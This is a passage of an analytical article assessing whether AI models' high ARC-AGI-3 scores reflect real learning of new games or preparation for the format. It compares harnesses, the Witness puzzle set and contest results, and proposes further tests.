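Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter, so the 99.9% score was not just a lucky result chosen from several runs. These runs also suggest that most of Astra's failures on the standard harness came from losing its reasoning between moves, since it could evidently work out nearly all the games when it kept that reasoning.

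The Provider Adapter result is better evidence of whether Astra can learn a new game, because remembering its own reasoning helps a model with almost any long task and reveals nothing about the games. The standard harness is safer for comparing companies. Opus 5's 30.2% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, since neither model had its maker's context management. Outsiders also can't read the hidden reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so they have less evidence of how a model solved a game.

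### Harnesses with human knowledge in them

Retaining a model's reasoning is different from telling it how to play. To find out how much people could help, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model write Python code to search and process the record of its earlier moves.

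Duke's harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game tr87 from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* takes these results as clear evidence that models can read the games, and that a harness built for familiar games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones.

The tr87 result supports only the point about reading the games. The harness carried over almost perfectly to tr87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, but it did not carry over to bp35. That game seems to be harder for people too. Six of 12 people finished the public version of tr87, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Average results for all 22 unseen public games would be much more informative than results for two games at opposite extremes.

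The foundation's 2026 contest, which runs entries offline on private games, provides better evidence. The first milestone closed on 30 June, and ARC Prize gave its prizes to three open-source systems. The winner, from Tufa Labs, uses a fairly small open model that plays by writing Python. Its developers found that hand-made tools made it worse. The third-placed developer said results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, and for his best run he switched off all the extra components he had built. These are reports from two teams, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that ideas tailored to the public games helped little on the private ones.

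The contest closed to entries on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December 2026. Entries can't call commercial models, so a low winning score would not contradict Astra's score.

People can raise scores on the public games almost as high as they like. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness that scored 95.3% on these games after the foundation put as much human knowledge into it as it could. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that won every public level and wrote manuals for the games. A second agent, based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42% after learning from those manuals. A player with a manual no longer has to discover the rules, which is the skill the test is supposed to measure.

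### Witness: another set of unfamiliar games

Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. If the model had become much better at learning new games in general, it should also have improved a great deal on games from other makers.

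In one game with common puzzle mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning said this pattern would fit a model trained on data from this genre of game, although Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

Kamradt, the foundation's president, disagreed with reading so much into two games. A puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and one bad result may be isolated. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less.

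The size of that difference is hard to judge because The Decoder doesn't report Opus 4.8's Witness score, the number of games or a margin of error. The two tests may also use different scales. Opus 4.8 started near zero on ARC-AGI-3, where the squared score keeps a system near zero until it plays about as efficiently as people. A test that gives more credit for slow or partial progress would show a smaller jump for the same improvement.

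The tie with Fable 5 looks like stronger evidence, because Opus 5 led by about 30% to 20% on ARC-AGI-3, but that lead may also have been partly luck. With 55 games, the margin of error for the difference between two such scores is up to about 16 points if the models' results are independent. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models played the same games.

Ning could settle much of this by running a dozen models on Witness and plotting their scores against their ARC-AGI-3 scores. If Opus 5 fell well below the trend line for the other models, its ARC-AGI-3 score would overstate its skill with new games. If it lay on the line, that would mean every model's score rises more slowly on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

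### Learning new games or preparing for a kind of game

The main evidence for real progress is Astra's performance on the private games, almost all of which it played at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The makers gave these games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public ones, and random or exhaustive search earns few points because every wasted action lowers the score. Astra's notes also show it working out rules. ARC Prize found that it recorded objects, controls and planned moves in a compact notation it invented during play.

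OpenAI also cites evidence from outside ARC-AGI-3, a recorded session in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. A single win is weak evidence, and much of the game was probably familiar to the model because it is a sequel to a well-known one.

The argument that companies prepared for the games starts from the foundation's argument about the earlier puzzles. A program can check whether a player has completed a level, so a company could generate games, let a model play them, and train it on the successful attempts. The tools for this are public. The foundation showed three games in July 2025. In January 2026 it released its game engine, which runs more than 2,000 frames a second on an ordinary developer's machine. Making varied games is harder than making varied grids, but companies with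 large budgets have had time to try.

The Decoder notes that Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain, and suggests that people may have labelled examples of good play in similar puzzles. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI did this for ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation could not easily detect it. The foundation wants its official leaderboard to show systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It can enforce this for the harness, which it runs itself, but it cannot inspect a commercial model's training data.

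Both explanations may be partly true. A model that has practised on thousands of different small games may learn habits that work for any new one, such as testing each control once and changing one thing at a time. People who play many video games learn such habits too. How Astra acquired the skill makes little difference to the claim that it can work out a new turn-based grid game without instructions, and the evidence for that claim is strong.

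Chollet's stricter notion of generalisation requires a situation that is new to the developer as well as the system. Every developer knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 by September 2026, which matters a great deal for any broader claim. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

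To see how far the skill extends, a tester could freeze Astra and give it games in an unpublished format, such as games where objects move while the player is thinking or where the only feedback is sound described in words. First-time human players would try both the new games and ARC-AGI-3, and the tester would use only new games that they found no harder. If Astra's scores dropped sharply on the new games and the human scores did not, that would suggest Astra had been prepared for the old format. A small drop would be much better evidence of general skill than another high score on ARC-AGI-3.

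The semi-private games can no longer measure improvement in the strongest models under the Provider Adapter. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, but a system can improve on the score of 99.9% by at most 0.1 percentage points.
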